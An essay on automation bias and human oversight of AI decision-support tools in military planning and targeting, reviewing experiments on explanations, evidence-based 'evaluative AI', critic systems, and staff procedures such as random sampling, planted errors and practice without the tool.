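Only the people with the language model's explanation did better than the AI alone, and even they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The results fit the maze experiments if a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a visual pattern. Cohen and colleagues didn't test whether this is true, and each group had only 20 people. If it is, a prose explanation would help an officer check whether a mission statement follows from the order, but would help less in checking whether a route suits the terrain.

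Longer explanations can also make people more confident without improving their judgement. Romeo and Conti report that people tend to find longer explanations more plausible, whether or not the explanations are right. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern with the visual puzzles when people went from no explanation to some, but they didn't compare long explanations with short ones.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured the effect more precisely by separating discrimination from threshold, which accuracy combines. Discrimination is how well someone tells true cases from false ones, and the threshold is how much evidence they want before saying yes. Suppose an analyst flags 80% of launchers and 20% of trucks, and later flags 90% of launchers and 34% of trucks. By the standard formula, discrimination hasn't changed, but the threshold has fallen. If launchers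 and trucks are equally common, accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, so it barely reflects the change in threshold.

Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations lowered people's threshold for answering yes, and those with explanations and signs of uncertainty lowered it most. Neither kind made people better at telling which sets contained the theme. People who knew more about the subject were better at this, but their thresholds were no different.

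A lower threshold for saying yes isn't always a fault. People without AI leaned strongly towards saying no in this task, and a crew watching for incoming missiles may want to say yes readily. For a strike near a hospital, the same shift would produce more mistaken yes answers, which are the worse kind of error in that case.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that software should often give no recommendation. In what he calls evaluative AI, the user chooses a possibility, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. An intelligence officer might ask about an attack in the north, then an attack in the south, and compare the evidence for each.

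One way to build this is to calculate a weight for each piece of evidence. For evidence *x* and hypothesis *h*, the weight is

log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

Evidence with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and evidence with a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the enemy would move bridging equipment forward 60% of the time before a northern attack and 20% otherwise. Seeing the equipment triples the odds of a northern attack, which raises an even chance to 75%. Suppose also that fuel dumps would be missing 10% of the time before such an attack and 50% otherwise. If they are missing, the odds fall by a factor of five, from 3:1 to 0.6:1, or about 38%. This assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent. A display that gave only "38%" would not show how much the estimate depends on the search for fuel dumps.

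Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the method on 302 people who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% |
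| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Showing evidence for every option reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 7, without taking extra time. If these rates stayed the same, this approach would reduce errors overall only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. The actual threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still choose the other wrong one. With a more accurate AI, a plain recommendation would lead to fewer errors, though they might be more serious.

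The evidence can also mislead. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence chose medium, but the right answer was high. The false army group in south-east England before the Normandy landings would have produced a similar display, with every report pointing to a landing at Calais.

People also took longer with evaluative AI in Benk and Miller's experiment. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, while those who saw only a recommendation spent 28.9 seconds. The first group was no more accurate, and its thresholds stayed close to those of people without AI.

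Experts may also want software to tell them what to do. In a survey for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 17 of 19 emergency and surgical doctors wanted the software to recommend treatments, and only three wanted details of how well the model performed. Doctors in later interviews worried about the legal consequences of rejecting a recommendation that stayed on the patient's record. Commanders could feel similar pressure to follow the software's advice if a later inquiry might read it.

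### A second system that argues back

A staff could have another AI argue against the recommended plan, so that planners see the objections without having to come up with them on their own. This is still mostly a proposal. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment that had people make 50 predictions with advice from several AIs and measured whether they felt pressure to conform. This setup differs from using one AI instructed to object, because the several advisers may all agree.

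A critic system told to object will do so every time, so its objection alone carries no information about whether a plan is sound. Suppose 90 of 100 plans are sound, and the critic makes a convincing case against eight of the ten flawed plans and 18 of the sound ones. If the staff drops every plan with a convincing objection, it will be right about 80 plans, ten fewer than if it had ignored the critic. If it instead checks those 26 objections and the checks are reliable, it will be right about 98. The critic should therefore have to name something a person can check, such as a bridge that the plan depends on and nobody has photographed for nine days. It also needs information that the first system lacks, or both may miss the same wrong entry in the data.

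### Procedures for a planning staff

A headquarters can adopt some of these ideas without new software. Experiments have tested only a few of them, and none of the tests used military staffs.

| Procedure | Main purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the plan's assumptions | Expose a false premise | Tested on office tasks, with unclear results |
| Say what would disprove the plan | Expose a fragile step | A similar prompt showed no benefit on the same tasks |
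| Assign someone to challenge the plan | Make disagreement part of a job | Recommended |
| Check a random sample in full | Detect a fall in the software's accuracy | Recommended; the calculation is standard statistics |
| Insert known errors | Measure reviewers' attention | Recommended; researchers do this in experiments |
| Practise without the tool | Preserve skill | Recommended |

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the first two in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people AI-drafted plans for writing tasks such as summarising an article, and put a deliberate error in three of the five plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the plan's most critical step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

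People who named assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the "what if" question, but the difference between the assumptions group and people given no prompt could be due to chance. Doing both exercises was no better. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although the group that answered only that question accepted the most faulty plans.

After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that naming assumptions made people less accurate than having no prompt. But the adjustment also reverses the other main rankings and makes plans with errors easier to judge than plans without. The statistical model probably had right and wrong answers swapped. If so, naming assumptions significantly improved accuracy. Until someone confirms this, the study only weakly supports naming assumptions, though the procedure takes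 little effort.

Written assumptions also have to reach the commander. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how an analyst can write a careful assessment, an AI can summarise it accurately and a manager can turn the summary into a briefing, yet the executive who approves the plan never sees the uncertainties it depends on. Hill does not test this theory, but the mechanism is plausible. If each of four handovers has an 80% chance of preserving a caveat, the commander will see it only 41% of the time. Even a one-page brief has room for its main assumption, which can be hard to find in a fifty-page one. A staff could require every version to carry the same short list of assumptions and name the person who can answer questions about each.

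An assigned challenger has permission to disagree, but also needs time and access to the original evidence. Romeo and Conti found no good evidence that making people accountable for a decision reduces automation bias on its own, but people who put more effort into checking did catch more errors. They also describe a hiring experiment in which people examined candidates less closely when a dashboard combined everything into one score. A challenger should therefore start from a plan's separate scores rather than its total.

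Sampling helps staff notice when a tool has become unreliable. Suppose they check 30 of 1,000 recommended targets, chosen at random, and spend half an hour on each. That takes 15 hours, compared with 500 for checking every target. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 26%. If the list contains a single wrong entry, as it might have at Minab, the chance is only 3%. Finding no errors in the sample therefore doesn't justify approving the rest without checks. Reviewers also need to go back to the original images and reports.

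Planting known errors tests the reviewers instead of the software. If a supervisor plants 20 false entries and the staff finds 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few entries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The result can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If the staff found 30 real errors in the same list, there were probably about 50 in total, leaving about 20 unfound, assuming real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Subtle real errors are probably harder to spot, which would make this estimate too low.

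Planted errors are dangerous in a live targeting system, where one that nobody removes could lead to a strike. It is safer to plant them in exercises or copies of old target lists. Supervisors should also tell reviewers their results soon afterwards, since quick feedback is one of the conditions for developing expertise.

### Extra checks in combat

The main objection to these measures is that they take time, which an enemy may use to fire or move. A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 recommendations would add up to more than eight hours of staff time. An air defence crew with a minute to react can't spend half of it waiting for advice. In such cases, showing the recommendation first is probably right, and the effort has to go into testing the software and setting its limits beforehand.

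Supporters of slower designs accept much of this. Miller concedes that recommendations may be the best approach for decisions made at scale, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends evaluative AI for consequential decisions when the user has time to explore the options. A headquarters could let software schedule routine fuel deliveries, with staff checking occasional samples, and require a written first judgement and a named challenger before a strike. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are grave or hard to reverse, spending half an hour on each of the 50 would take ten reviewers two and a half hours.

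Someone still has to decide which 50 are grave, and a rule that relies on the software's labels can miss the mislabelled targets that most need checking. A rule that reserved extra checks for buildings marked as civilian would have missed the school at Minab. A rule that required them for any action that can't be undone would have included the school, because no strike can be undone. But it would also have covered thousands of other strikes in a campaign of that size, so commanders would have to add reviewers or strike more slowly. When analysts choose targets weeks before a war, the extra checks need not slow the fighting.

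### Loss of skill with long use

These procedures depend on officers who can recognise a bad plan, and years of using the software may weaken that ability. Bainbridge predicted a similar loss of skill among plant operators. Patriot officers' skills had also atrophied before the 2003 war, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the focus on ballistic missiles may have eroded those skills more than the automation did.

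The evidence on current AI is still limited. Hill cites a survey in which office workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, but points out that it doesn't show that the tool caused a decline. People who think less critically may trust AI more readily. A better study would test officers' unaided planning before and after a year of using the software, and compare their results with those of similar officers who didn't use it.

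Some lost skills matter more than others. Forgetting how to format an air tasking order probably does little harm if the staff keeps a template. But an officer who can no longer estimate whether a convoy will arrive before the guns run short of ammunition has lost a fallback for when the network fails and a way to notice that the software's answer is wrong.

The form of the advice may affect how much people learn while using it. In Benk and Miller's experiment, everyone's discrimination improved with practice, and it improved most in the group that saw evidence without a recommendation. The task was only 20 puzzles and took about 35 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how people would learn over a career.

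The obvious precaution is for officers to practise regularly without the tool. They could plan some exercises by hand and, in one routine case out of ten, make their own estimate before opening the software's answer. At 20 recommendations a day, that is two extra estimates. If the staff recorded both answers and the outcome, they would gradually learn how often officers would improve on the software's answer and how often they would make it worse.
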